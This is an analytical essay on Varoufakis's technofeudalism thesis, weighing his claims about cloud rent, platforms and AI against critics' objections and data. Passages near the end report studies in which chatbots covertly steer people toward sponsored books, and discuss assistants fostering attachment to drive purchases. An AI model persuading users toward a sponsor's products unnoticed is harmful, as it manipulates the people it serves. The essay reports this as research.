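# Yanis Varoufakis on technofeudalism, cloud capital and power over AI

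## What Varoufakis claims about cloud capital and the end of capitalism

Yanis Varoufakis, a Greek economist and politician, argues that capitalism has ended and been replaced by a system he calls technofeudalism, which the owners of large digital platforms dominate. He was born in Athens in 1961 and taught economics in Britain, Australia and the United States before entering politics (Penguin, *Yanis Varoufakis*). He was Greece's finance minister from January to July 2015 (ZNetwork, *Yanis Varoufakis*), when the country was negotiating a bailout with its European creditors. He left office after telling them that their terms were lousy (Lichtenberg, *Did capitalism already die and nobody noticed?*, 2024).

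Varoufakis set out the thesis in *Technofeudalism: What Killed Capitalism* (2023). The book is written as a letter to his father, who asked him in 1993 whether networked computers would make capitalism impossible to overthrow or expose its weak point. In August 2026 he restated the case for Marxist readers in a long essay on ZNetwork. A shorter version ran in the magazine Jacobin as *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*.

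### Commodity, market, profit and rent

The argument depends on four ordinary words that Varoufakis uses in strict senses, taken mostly from Marx and the classical economists. A commodity is a good or service that someone produces in order to sell it, so bread baked for a friend is not a commodity. Varoufakis defines a market as "any decentralised trading site where buyers and sellers meet freely and spontaneously". By this definition, a market may have many sellers or only one, but it cannot have a central authority that decides who meets whom.

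Profit is what a firm keeps from its sales after paying wages, interest, rent and fees. Rent is any payment above the minimum needed to bring something to sale. The two look alike on a balance sheet, since both are money left over after costs, but competition affects them differently. Sony made large profits on the Walkman until imitators eroded them. A landlord in a neighbourhood that others are improving can collect higher rent without doing anything, and the rent rises faster when the neighbours are more enterprising.

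In the ZNetwork essay, Varoufakis ties his concept of cloud rent to absolute rent, an older and narrower idea in David Ricardo and Marx. Absolute rent is what a landowner charges merely for permission to use the land. If a platform's fee is likewise a charge for access, one doesn't have to work out how much of it exceeds the cost of the service provided, as the standard definition of rent would require.

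### The two causes

The book traces the change to the privatisation of the internet and to the money central banks created after the 2008 financial crisis.

The Pentagon financed the early internet, and researchers and enthusiasts built it. Its protocols, the shared languages in which computers exchange messages, were free for anyone to use and still carry email and web pages. Varoufakis compares what followed, from the mid-1990s on, with the enclosures, the privatisation of common land in Britain that left peasants dependent on wages. This time, he argues, companies fenced off identity. Governments gave people no public means of proving who they are online, so people must rely on a bank, Google or Uber. With a public means, he suggests, a traveller could announce a trip to the airport and let every licensed driver, and the metro, make an offer. Instead, the traveller gives personal details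 to one company, whose algorithm picks the driver.

The second cause was the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks created vast sums of money and passed them to the banks, while governments cut public spending. With their customers poorer, ordinary firms saw little reason to build new factories, so they used cheap loans to buy back their own shares. Share prices rose whether or not companies made a profit. The founders of technology firms borrowed against their rising shares and spent the money on server farms, cables, warehouses and AI laboratories. Varoufakis argues that central-bank money thus replaced profit as the driver of investment.

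His favourite piece of evidence comes from the morning of 12 August 2020, when Britain announced that its national income had fallen by 20.4%. Traders had expected a drop of no more than 15%, yet the London stock market rose by 2.3%. He infers that traders were counting on another flood of new money. One morning's trading illustrates the idea better than it supports it, and he concedes that central banks' money reached data centres only indirectly. He also asks whether the platforms' power would fade once central banks stopped supplying new money. They did stop, and in 2022 the big American technology companies lost $4 trillion in share value. He answers that the machines had already been built by then and kept their power to collect rent, much as America kept its railways after the bubble that had paid for them burst.

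### How a shopping assistant earns rent

Marxists see capital as both equipment and power over people who have no capital. Varoufakis tells the story of Thomas Peel, an Englishman who sailed to Western Australia in 1829 with 350 workers, tools, seeds and £50,000 in cash. Peel still had his equipment and money after he arrived, but land was plentiful, so the workers didn't have to work for him and left to farm for themselves.

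Varoufakis argues that cloud capital adds a new kind of power to this old one. His standard example is Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Users first train it by asking for music, lights or milk, since every request reveals a habit. Its software measures how people respond to its suggestions and adjusts itself towards whatever goal its engineers have set, a technique called reinforcement learning. As the suggestions improve, users come to trust them and so reveal more.

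By selecting which songs, films and products its users come across, the system then begins to shape the tastes it at first only recorded. Eventually it recommends a particular electric bicycle and offers to order it at once. When the user agrees, the system's owner, who had no part in making the bicycle, takes a commission that Varoufakis puts at up to 40% of the price.

Television advertising also implanted desires, but it could not adapt its message to each viewer or deliver the goods it advertised. Varoufakis therefore describes cloud capital as a "produced means of behavioural modification", whereas a plough or a lathe is a produced means of making other things. Whether hardware counts as cloud capital depends on how it is used. He counts Amazon's servers as ordinary capital when the company rents out space on them, but as cloud capital when they run Alexa's recommendations.

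Varoufakis describes this process but does not measure it. Neither the book's chapter on cloud capital nor the 2026 essay cites a study of how much an assistant's advice changes what people buy.

### An illustration with a $100 item

In a hypothetical example, an item sells for $100 and costs $55 to make. A seller who reaches the buyer without a platform keeps $45. If the sale goes through a platform that charges 40% of the price, the platform's owner takes $40 and the seller keeps $5. The fee changes how the $45 surplus is divided but not its size.

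The comparison holds only if the seller could have found the same buyer at the same price without help, and if the $40 pays for no storage, delivery or advertising that the seller would otherwise have had to buy. If either condition fails, part of the commission is payment for a service.

In WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), the interviewer asked Varoufakis how a platform's charges differ from the rent a shopkeeper pays in a mall. He answered that the mall's rent is fixed, while a platform takes a share of every sale. If a shop's rent is $4,000 a month, it pays $40 per item when it sells 100 items a month and $4 per item when it sells 1,000. A seller on a platform that takes $40 per item pays that amount on each one, however many it sells.

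Everyone in the illustration belongs to one of Varoufakis's classes. The owner of the platform is a cloudalist. The manufacturer left with $5 is a vassal capitalist, who still owns a factory and employs people but depends on the platform to reach customers. If a link disappeared, the manufacturer could lose most of them. The warehouse workers who pack the item are cloud proles, because algorithms set their pace; Varoufakis cites a requirement at Amazon to scan 1,800 packages an hour. The buyer is a cloud serf, whose searches, clicks and reviews improve the system for no pay. Many cloud proles are also cloud serfs outside working hours.

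Varoufakis sees nothing essentially new in the conditions of cloud proles, which he thinks any nineteenth-century factory worker would recognise. He considers cloud serfs new because they build up someone else's capital without a wage and mostly by choice. To show how much cloud serfs contribute, he says that companies such as General Motors pay out about 80% of their income in wages, while Big Tech's workers receive less than 1% of their firms' revenues. He gives no source for either figure, and the two are not directly comparable because one is a share of income and the other a share of revenue.

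### The argument as premises

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Cloud capital steers people's behaviour directly.
2. A site where an algorithm makes every match between buyer and seller is not a market.
3. Income from controlling access to such a site is rent, not profit.
4. Rent of this kind now dominates the accumulation of wealth.

Therefore technofeudalism has superseded capitalism.

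Critics dispute every one of these premises. The first rests on the Alexa mechanism, which Varoufakis expects AI to make far more powerful.

To illustrate the second claim, he likes to say that anyone who enters amazon.com has left capitalism. He asks readers to imagine a town where one man, Jeff, owns every shop and takes a cut of each sale, and where Jeff's algorithm shows two people walking side by side different streets. He argues that even under a monopoly, customers can talk to one another and organise a boycott, whereas on Amazon, buyers and sellers meet only as the algorithm arranges. He likens the site to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, which also matched millions of buyers and sellers centrally, though Gosplan at least professed to serve the common good. His argument depends largely on how he defines a market. If a market must be decentralised, a site that matches buyers and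 sellers centrally is not one, however many sellers compete on it.

Apple is the main example for the third premise. By inviting outside developers to write programs for the iPhone, the company gained thousands of programs that its own engineers could never have produced. Nokia or Sony might have built a better phone, but developers had little reason to write for a device with few users, and users had little reason to buy a phone with few programs. Only Google, which already had its search engine, Gmail and YouTube, managed to set up a serious rival store. Developers had to sell where the customers were, and Apple charged them 30% of their revenues. Varoufakis regards this charge as a digital form of ground rent, because the developers do the work and Apple charges them for access to its store.

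Varoufakis's argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the least supported. He told WIRED that, by his own calculations, cloud rent takes between 35% and 40% of GDP, but he did not show how he arrived at the figure. In the ZNetwork essay he still maintains that rents are overtaking profits, but he also writes that the question is hard to settle with data because rents and profits have always been hard to tell apart and digital technology makes separating them harder.

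He then falls back on history, arguing that Adam Smith was right to announce a new commercial society in the 1770s even though the feudal part of the British economy was still larger. This claim is weaker than the fourth premise, because it would allow cloud rent to be the smaller share of income today, provided that it is taking over.

The conclusion also depends on the essay's definition of capitalism as a system in which profit is the main driver of wealth and economic activity passes through markets. In *The Age of Cloud Capital*, an excerpt from the book, Varoufakis grants that markets and profits are still everywhere, as they were under feudalism, and claims only that they are no longer central. A reader who defines capitalism by private ownership of capital and the hiring of wage labour could accept all four premises and still call the result capitalism. By 2026 Varoufakis had moved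 closer to this view. He now calls the choice between "capitalism" and "technofeudalism" a matter of judgement and accepts that Marxists can defend either term.

### What he does not claim

Varoufakis begins the ZNetwork essay by rejecting three misreadings of his argument. One is that the world is returning to feudalism. Feudal lords lived off land they already held, whereas Alphabet and Meta invest heavily in new machines and are as driven as Ford or Edison were. He is partly responsible for this misreading, since the preface to his 2023 book says that people have gone back to being serfs.

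He also does not claim that rent is new. Ricardo warned two centuries ago that landlords would take a growing share of the economy's surplus. Twentieth-century conglomerates later collected monopoly rents by restricting output and advertising heavily, and finance added more rents from the 1970s. Capitalism survived all of these, so a rise in rent cannot by itself prove that capitalism is over. The case has to rest on cloud capital being a different kind of capital, one that makes nothing for sale and yields only power over what people do.

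He also rejects the popular idea that data is the new land. Companies do make money from the personal data they collect, but if their power came only from collecting it, a law giving people full property rights over their data would end that power. He doubts that something a single law could undo should be called a new economic system.

These denials separate him from three writers who addressed the subject before him. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* focuses on surveillance and the extraction of data, whereas Varoufakis focuses on machines that create desires and bypass markets. Cédric Durand published a French book on techno-feudalism in 2020. Varoufakis reads him as treating the platforms as monopolies comparable to water or electricity companies, and thinks this misses the arrival of a new ruling class. McKenzie Wark's *Capital Is Dead* (2019) is closer to his view,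 because Wark also believes that a new mode of production has begun. But Wark holds that the people who control flows of information have displaced capital, while Varoufakis holds that capital has changed form and is stronger than ever.

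## Economists' and other critics' objections, and his replies

Most people who have criticised Varoufakis at length share his left-wing politics, and few of them are economists. Henry Snow is a labour historian, and Evgeny Morozov is a technology writer with a doctorate in the history of science. David Addison and Merle Eisenberg are medieval historians, Andrea Komlosy is an economic historian, Geoff Mann is a geographer and Boris Kagarlitsky is a sociologist.

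Economists outside the Marxist tradition have largely ignored the book. One exception is Claus Vistesen, an economist who follows the eurozone. In *A new feudalism?*, he agrees that platforms collect rent and attributes it to network effects, in which each new user makes a platform more useful to the others, so one or two firms end up with almost everyone. He also gives the case for the technology companies, that they supply steadily better products at lower quality-adjusted prices. On this view, rent is a cost to weigh against a productivity boom, and the argument doesn't require a new economic system.

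### Is a platform a market?

Varoufakis (2025) made his fullest comparison between Amazon and Gosplan in the online magazine UnHerd. He writes that Gosplan first matched supply with demand and only then set prices, to serve political aims such as keeping basic goods affordable. He argues that Amazon works in the same order. When a shopper searches for an espresso machine, an algorithm that knows the shopper's spending habits picks the vendors, then steers the shopper towards the highest price they will accept, because Amazon takes a percentage.

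On Amazon, however, sellers usually set prices before the company's software matches them with buyers. Independent sellers account for more than half of the items sold there and set their own prices. The software considers those prices when it chooses which offer to feature, so a seller can win business by charging less. Gosplan also told factories what to produce, whereas Amazon's sellers choose their own products, bear their own losses and can leave.

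Amazon sellers' freedom to set prices has limits. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that when sellers offer lower prices on other sites, Amazon punishes them by making their products hard to find. If this is true, Amazon influences prices well beyond its own site. But it does so by pressuring sellers who still set prices themselves, which is a familiar use of monopoly power.

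Uber resembles Gosplan more closely, since its software both picks the driver and sets the fare. In the ZNetwork essay, Varoufakis says that Uber offers reluctant drivers higher rates, encourages them to borrow for better cars and then cuts their pay once they are in debt. He cites no study for this. He also grants that these practices are "hyper-capitalist" and says that Uber goes beyond capitalism only when data from its trips helps other companies' digital assistants sell things, so his case does not rest on an algorithm setting the price.

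Economists usually analyse such companies using the theory of two-sided platforms, which Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole developed in the early 2000s. A two-sided platform serves two groups, each of which benefits from the other's presence, and decides how much to charge each. Credit-card networks, newspapers and shopping malls are examples. Often one group pays little or nothing while the other covers the costs, so a free service does not by itself show that a firm no longer operates in a market.

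A stock exchange poses a harder problem for Varoufakis's definition. A central computer matches buy and sell orders, and the traders never meet. If central matching were enough to abolish a market, the New York Stock Exchange would not be one. He could answer that an exchange applies published rules to everyone, while Amazon keeps its ranking method secret and profits from the result. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on who controls the rules and whom they favour, and no longer on whether trade is decentralised.

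He has also stretched the Gosplan comparison to cover the inside of a company. He told The New Statesman (2023) that an employee who walks into Google leaves the market and enters a centrally planned operation. The same is true of any large firm, so this kind of planning has been part of capitalism for as long as large firms have existed. Ronald Coase, a British economist, argued in 1937 that firms exist because directing people is often cheaper than bargaining with them over every task.

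### The Instacart price tests

Varoufakis's best evidence that algorithms destroy markets concerns Instacart, an American company that delivers groceries from thousands of shops. He argues that its software records each customer's habits and varies prices so thoroughly that nobody can compare them between people, times or shops. He adds that it lets retailers collude, sometimes without their managers' knowledge, and that every major American retailer now copies the practice. His source is a documentary by More Perfect Union, a left-wing media organisation.

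More Perfect Union had worked on an investigation that the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative published in December 2025. More than 400 volunteers put the same groceries from the same shops into their Instacart baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that it never based its price tests on individual shoppers' characteristics. It ended the tests later that month.

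The investigation supports part of his claim, since shoppers were paying different prices for the same box of cereal and could not tell from the app. The investigation did not establish that Instacart tailored prices to each person's past behaviour, or that shops were colluding. The volunteers also compared prices between people, which he says the software prevents, although it took an organised effort. He acknowledges in a note that price discrimination, meaning charging people different amounts according to what they will pay, is as old as markets. Software can therefore make price discrimination worse without ending markets.

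### Competition, rivalry and leaving

Platforms fight one another for users. Varoufakis calls this rivalry, which he distinguishes from market competition. Medieval lords lured peasants away from each other's estates, and the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, fought Danish kings over trade routes, but none of them was competing in a market. He thinks TikTok's success against Instagram was also rivalry, whereas Toyota beat General Motors through market competition, by selling better cars for less.

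Varoufakis treats TikTok's rise as feudal rather than as ordinary competition, and says the same of Disney Plus and Netflix because they offer different films. Snow (2023), in *We're Still Living Under Capitalism, Not Techno-Feudalism*, replies that people moved to TikTok because its algorithm was better at finding videos they liked. Snow adds that if offering different films made streaming services feudal, Coca-Cola and Pepsi would be feudal too, because each owns its own recipe and brand.

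Snow has the stronger argument in this exchange. In a later essay, Varoufakis says that market competition depends on changes in price and quality. An app that shows people more of what they want is a better product, so by his own standard TikTok won through market competition. His medieval evidence also supports him less than he supposes. One of his examples is the period after the Black Death, when landowners bid against one another for scarce workers, which looks much like an early labour market.

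Snow also objects to calling users serfs, because people can quit a platform and often do. Varoufakis replies that this freedom is only formal. Someone who has spent years building up contacts, reviews and ratings loses them by leaving, and every further post adds to what they would lose. This is sound as a point about switching costs, since an Uber driver with a high rating has a reason to stay regardless of the app's quality.

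But this reply weakens Varoufakis's comparison of users to serfs. He borrows it from Marx, who applied it to wage workers, who are free to quit any particular employer but have to work for someone. Serfs were not even formally free to leave. If users are trapped in the way Marx described, they resemble wage workers, the characteristic class of capitalism. Snow had already drawn that conclusion about people who make videos for a living, describing them as workers with uncertain wages.

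### Are the platforms' earnings rent?

Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), treats Google as an ordinary capitalist firm that invests heavily in machinery to produce search results, much as another firm might to produce steel. Varoufakis replies that Google doesn't sell search results to the people who receive them, so the results are not commodities in Marx's sense and the machines that produce them are not ordinary capital.

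Snow answers that Google sells the results to advertisers. Advertising brought in about three-quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2024. Advertisers bid against one another for places beside the results, and Google usually charges them when someone clicks. Search results are therefore a means of producing something Google sells, even though users pay nothing for them. Varoufakis accepts this reasoning for commercial television, which gave away programmes to sell viewers' attention and which he regards as capitalist.

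He tries to separate the two cases by saying that Google and Alexa hold a two-way conversation with each user and so can change what that person wants. This may make Google's advertising more powerful than a television commercial, but Google is still selling advertising, so his reply to Morozov fails. The price of an advertisement may still include rent. In 2024 an American federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and could raise the price of text advertisements without losing business to competitors. By the standard definition, some of Google's income from those advertisements is rent, and monopoly is enough to explain it.

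Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is more awkward for Varoufakis. In an August 2025 article in *Le Monde diplomatique*, Morozov noted that Amazon makes most of its money by selling computing services to other companies. AWS did earn about 58% of Amazon's operating profit in 2024, according to the company's accounts. Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, took the article as a critique of Durand's own version of the thesis.

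Varoufakis concedes the fact but says that customers such as Uber, Airbnb and Meta use the rented servers to run cloud capital of their own. He concludes that AWS and these customers are in effect partners in a joint venture. Partners share gains and losses, however, whereas AWS charges its customers for the computing they use whether or not they make money. Supplying these companies doesn't make AWS a business like theirs, just as building flats for a landlord doesn't make the builder a landlord. AWS also serves many banks and other ordinary businesses.

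Varoufakis has also changed his own position. In a column in the Taipei Times (2025), he put Amazon at the top of the technofeudal order because so many other firms depend on its subsidiary AWS. By August 2026 he was saying that a company renting out server space is selling a commodity like any other. If his later view is right, most of the operating profit of Amazon, his favourite example of a feudal lord, is capitalist profit. Jacobin's *It’s Not Neofeudalism, It’s Hypercapitalism* (2026) applies the same point to Google and similar companies, which build and run infrastructure that other businesses use.

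His case is strongest on the fees that Amazon charges sellers, although the figures in circulation measure different things. Varoufakis says "up to 40%" of the price. Doctorow (2023), in *Cory Doctorow reviews my TECHNOFEUDALISM for truthdig*, a sympathetic review by a writer and campaigner on technology, puts the figure at 51 cents in every dollar. Marketplace Pulse, a research firm that studies online sellers, also arrived at about half for 2022, and showed what the total contained:

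| Charge | Share of the sale price | What the seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | usually 8–15% | permission to sell on the site |
| Storage and delivery | 20–35% | warehousing, packing and shipping |
| Advertising | up to 15% | a better position in search results |

On a $100 sale with a $15 commission, $25 for delivery and $10 for advertising, Amazon receives $50, but only the commission and the advertising, $25 in all, are payments for reaching customers. The seller would have to pay somebody to store and deliver the product anyway. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because the Federal Trade Commission also alleges that Amazon pushes sellers into using its warehouses by making fast-delivery status depend on it. Even so, calling the whole 40% or 51% rent treats payment for a lorry driver's work as rent.

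Mainstream economists would attribute the excessive part of these fees to monopoly power, or to monopsony power, which is the power of a buyer whose suppliers have nowhere else to sell. Varoufakis uses the same terms, describing Uber as a monopsonist and saying that Big Tech has monopsony power over conventional firms. He also gives an example from Doctorow, in which a business that gets only 10% of its revenue through Google may be unable to afford to lose it, and Google can exploit this by pushing the business down the search results. This shows how a platform can charge more than its service costs even if the market has not disappeared.

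### Does rent dominate?

Varoufakis told New Left Review that the capitalist sector is now "relatively small" beside the cloud-rent sector, and earlier put cloud rent at 35–40% of GDP. Nobody can measure cloud rent exactly, but the platform companies' revenues give an upper limit. In 2024 Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined worldwide revenues of about $1.8 trillion, equal to about 6% of American GDP, and that includes their sales of iPhones, groceries and server time. Adding Uber, Airbnb and Instacart hardly changes the total. His figure is several times too high unless cloud rent includes a great deal of money that platform owners never receive.

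The platforms' share is larger by other measures, but still a minority. The US Census Bureau put online sales at about 16% of American retail sales in 2024, and Amazon made only some of those. The five companies' net profits came to about $400 billion, a little over a tenth of all American corporate profits after tax. That is an extraordinary amount for five firms, but it overstates their rent because it includes profit from phones and software.

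He also cites the stock market, whose value he says would collapse without the companies that depend on cloud rent. But share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, whether as rent or profit. The UnHerd article begins with the seven most valuable technology companies and ends by contrasting them with the old industrialists, who "actually produced things". Three of the seven, though, Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, get most of their revenue from selling chips, phones and cars.

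Varoufakis argues that accounts mislead because accountants record rent and profit in the same column. He uses this argument to answer Snow, who pointed out that Alexa had lost Amazon billions of dollars. In his view the loss is illusory because Amazon sells the speakers cheaply and recovers the money through purchases that its accountants don't attribute to Alexa. This could be true, and researchers could test it by comparing what people spend on Amazon before and after they acquire a speaker with the spending of similar people who never buy one. Without such a comparison, he has not shown that this income exists.

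Varoufakis is right that no accounting standard separates rent from profit. But Amazon publishes what it collects from outside sellers ($156 billion in 2024) and from advertising ($56 billion), and a researcher could subtract estimated storage and delivery costs. This would give a rough estimate of rent, but one good enough to distinguish 4% of GDP from 40%.

The larger difficulty is that he has defended his premise in a way that allows cloud rent to be a small share of the economy. If Adam Smith could describe commercial society while it was still the smaller part of the economy, cloud rent need not be dominant yet. It should at least be growing faster than profit, and a decade in which it did not would ordinarily count against him. But in his 2026 model, cloud rents fall in some phases and shrink in the long run, so he could reconcile that result with his premise too. To make the premise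 testable, he would have to say how large a share cloud rent should reach, and by when.

### Is "feudalism" the right name?

Historians object that Varoufakis gets feudalism wrong. Kagarlitsky (2026) wrote *Yanis Varoufakis’s ‘Technofeudalism’* in a Russian penal colony, where he is serving a sentence for opposing the war in Ukraine. He accepts almost all of Varoufakis's account of what happened after 2008 but disputes the claim that feudalism was an economy based on rent. In classical feudalism, he argues, lords took labour or crops directly from peasants. They did not own their land in the modern sense, since the king, the lord and the village could all have rights over the same field. Rent in the modern sense spread when capitalism was already displacing this system. If he is right, a growing role for rent is poor evidence of a move away from capitalism.

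Morozov adds that Marxists usually distinguish feudalism from capitalism by how the powerful obtain their income. Feudal lords relied on law, custom and the threat of violence, while capitalists rely on people's need to earn money. Sellers pay Amazon's commission because the customers are there, so by this test the relationship is capitalist. Varoufakis told New Left Review that he doesn't accept this distinction and takes his definition from Marx's account of the shift from rent to profit. Morozov's own view of capitalism is broader. Jacobin (2023) summarises him as arguing that dispossession and coercion have always been central to the system, so finding them in Silicon Valley is no surprise.

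Addison and Eisenberg (2025), in *Capitalism Is Changing, but Not Into “Neofeudalism”*, think that feudal vocabulary causes more confusion than it clears up. In their view, writers who use it draw on different and contradictory versions of the Middle Ages, and are describing a shift within capitalism. Komlosy (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Rezension*, a review of the German translation, under a headline that calls the diagnosis strong and the term wrong. According to the review's summary, data centres and profits lie behind the cloud.

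Snow argues that Varoufakis's favourite historical comparison, the enclosures, undermines his case. The enclosures helped to create capitalism by turning land and labour into things people could buy and sell, so if companies really did enclose the internet, the likely result would be more capitalism. Varoufakis has not answered this directly. His closest reply is that platforms channel trade away from markets, but that depends on his disputed definition of a market.

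Mann's objection is political. He calls the thesis "exculpatory", in a passage that Varoufakis quotes, because a system that is already dead can't be blamed for the misery it causes. Capitalists could present themselves as fellow victims of the technology companies. The worry has some basis, since Varoufakis was surprised to find Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the book's admirers. Varoufakis replies that cloud capital grew out of capitalism's own logic and was not an accident that better regulation could have avoided. That answers the charge of letting capitalism off, but the more fully this logic explains the platforms, the less reason there is to place them outside capitalism.

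Varoufakis has become less insistent on the name. In 2023, in a passage quoted in California DSA's *Book Review*, he wrote that it was "quite wrong" to think it doesn't matter what people call the system, and compared the question with the careful use of the word "fascist". By 2026 he accepted either name and described the present economy as both capitalist and technofeudal. He also offers "cloudalism" as an alternative to "technofeudalism", a term that Snow had suggested in 2023 would have made a better title and a better argument.

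## His forecast for AI and the economy

Varoufakis argues that platforms were using older and simpler algorithms to collect large cloud rents well before ChatGPT. He expects AI to multiply those rents and then ruin both the platforms and the capitalist firms they depend on. He set out this forecast in February 2026, added a formal model in August, and restated the forecast in September as an argument about productivity.

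### The two faces of AI

In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) compares AI to Janus, the Roman god with one face looking to the past and one to the future. He agrees both with people who think AI is a bubble and with those who think it is about to triumph.

The backward-looking face is the business of selling subscriptions. He regards a ChatGPT subscription as a commodity like car insurance, so the company selling it has to compete on price and quality. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a free chatbot that he considers as good as ChatGPT and far cheaper to build. He concludes that any start-up can wipe out the profits of a company that sells AI. He also argues that the costs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, grow exponentially while subscription revenue grows roughly in a straight line.

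Varoufakis foresees an AI assistant that would work like the Alexa of his earlier example, but with human-sounding conversation and years of memory. It would keep its users company and predict how far it could push a recommendation before annoying them. He thinks switching to a rival would then feel "closer to a heart-wrenching divorce than to finding another e-shop".

In the ZNetwork essay, Varoufakis argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of their existing businesses, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has no such income. He expects OpenAI to run out of money unless it moves into modifying behaviour.

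However, the DeepSeek argument applies to assistants as well as subscriptions. A start-up that can give away a chatbot could also give away an assistant that takes no commission. Only users' attachment to their current assistant would protect the larger companies, so his forecast depends on that attachment being very strong.

### What happened to the subscription business

Varoufakis names Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as one of the suppliers of an AI commodity. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. This twelvefold increase is not linear growth. Much of the revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, so Anthropic earns more as they use Claude more. Many of these customers chose to pay for a better model when they could have used a cheaper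 one.

The costs give Varoufakis more support. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter, down from 144% in the one before.

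Other writers also expect financial trouble. Storm (2026) argues in *Russell's Teapot* that the American AI bubble has peaked, citing among other signs AI firms' inability to recover their costs and a growing price war. Collins (2026), in *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, puts the cost of AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion so far and reports that earning it back might require replacing 250 million jobs.

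Varoufakis claims that selling AI cannot stay profitable. The evidence for this would be prices falling to cost across the industry, including for the best models. A crash alone would not prove him right, because companies can go bankrupt by building too much even while demand is booming. Many telecoms companies went bankrupt this way around 2001, and people went on paying for internet access.

### Can an assistant collect rent?

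OpenAI has moved some way in the direction he predicted. In September 2025 it began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee, but in March 2026 it shifted payment back towards merchants' own checkouts. In early 2026 it began showing advertisements to American users of its free and cheapest versions. OpenAI says these appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. If so, it is selling attention much as commercial television does, a business Varoufakis counts as capitalist. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep advertising out of Claude, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

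Amazon launched Alexa+, the AI version of its assistant, in February 2025 and includes it in Prime membership. In January 2026, Amazon said people were shopping through Alexa+ about three times as much as through the old version. It had earlier said that customers who used Rufus, its shopping chatbot, were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. These figures don't show that either assistant changed what anyone wanted, since someone who asks a chatbot to compare kettles probably already meant to buy one.

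Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this problem in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In their experiment, about 2,000 people chose a book from an online catalogue, some with an ordinary search engine and others by talking to a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search engine displayed those books prominently, 22% of people chose one, compared with 61% when the chatbot tried to persuade them to. Most didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and labelling the books as sponsored made little difference.

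This is better evidence than any Varoufakis cites for his first premise, that cloud capital steers behaviour. But it concerns a single low-stakes choice, and doesn't show that a chatbot can create a lasting desire or persuade people to spend much more.

The importance he gives to an assistant's memory of its user has less support. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. These were short conversations about politics, so years of companionship might have a stronger effect.

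Some users do become attached. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people protested that it brought the model back within days. Oman Observer's *AI addicts won't make better workers* (2026) similarly warns that the companies with the largest computing centres could make chatbot addiction widespread by exploiting people's wish for friendly conversation. Other users leave easily. At the end of February 2026, after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. Varoufakis had compared switching to a divorce about two weeks earlier.

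### The productivity illusion

In a September 2026 column for Project Syndicate, Varoufakis argued that both sides in the debate about an AI bubble misunderstand productivity. The Costa Rican newspaper El Financiero published the column as *La ilusión de la productividad de la IA*. Optimists expect AI to raise productivity enormously, while pessimists such as the economist Daron Acemoglu doubt it. Varoufakis thinks AI will devastate capitalism whoever is right. He accepts that people will complete far more tasks per hour, and says they already do, but he expects the monetary value they produce per hour to fall.

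Suppose a paralegal checks 10 contracts a day at $100 each, bringing in $1,000. With AI, the same person checks five times as many, but competition pushes the price down to $15, so the daily income they bring in falls by a quarter, to $750.

Varoufakis argues that earlier inventions enlarged markets even as they destroyed trades. Cars ruined saddlers and farriers but created work for road builders, mechanics and petrol-station attendants. He expects AI to eliminate whole professions, from translators to architects, and create far fewer jobs in return. In June, *The transhumanist future is closer than you think* (Varoufakis and Munchau, 2026) had already discussed AI's success with difficult mathematics as a threat to the labour market.

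He also expects AI to turn more markets into cloud fiefs and more profits into rent. In *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (Varufakis 2026, Czech translation), he predicts that the profit rate of capitalist firms will drop sharply and total wages will fall with it. He thinks neither more central-bank money nor a basic income of any politically acceptable size could then prevent a collapse.

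He makes a partial exception for China, where companies are combining AI with robots. He says this may increase the output of goods and, at least in the short term, net revenue. Western companies mostly use AI agents in services, such as office work, law and hospitals. But services that are sold are also commodities, so this difference doesn't explain why money value should fall in the West.

A fall in the price of one service doesn't reduce total money value either. The paralegal's clients spend $250 a day less on contracts, and if they spend it on something else, another business receives it. Cloud rent also leaves the total unchanged, since a commission only moves money from the seller to the platform. For the total to fall, people have to spend less overall. Workers who lose their wages would spend less, but Varoufakis also says that the platforms' owners will invest their rents in more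 machines, and that money becomes income for chipmakers, builders and power companies. His forecast therefore requires this investment to stop, or to fall well short of the wages that workers lose.

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, is pessimistic for a different reason. He estimated in 2024 that over ten years AI would add less than 1% to what the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he called the largest AI companies extractive but dismissed talk of capitalism turning into technofeudalism.

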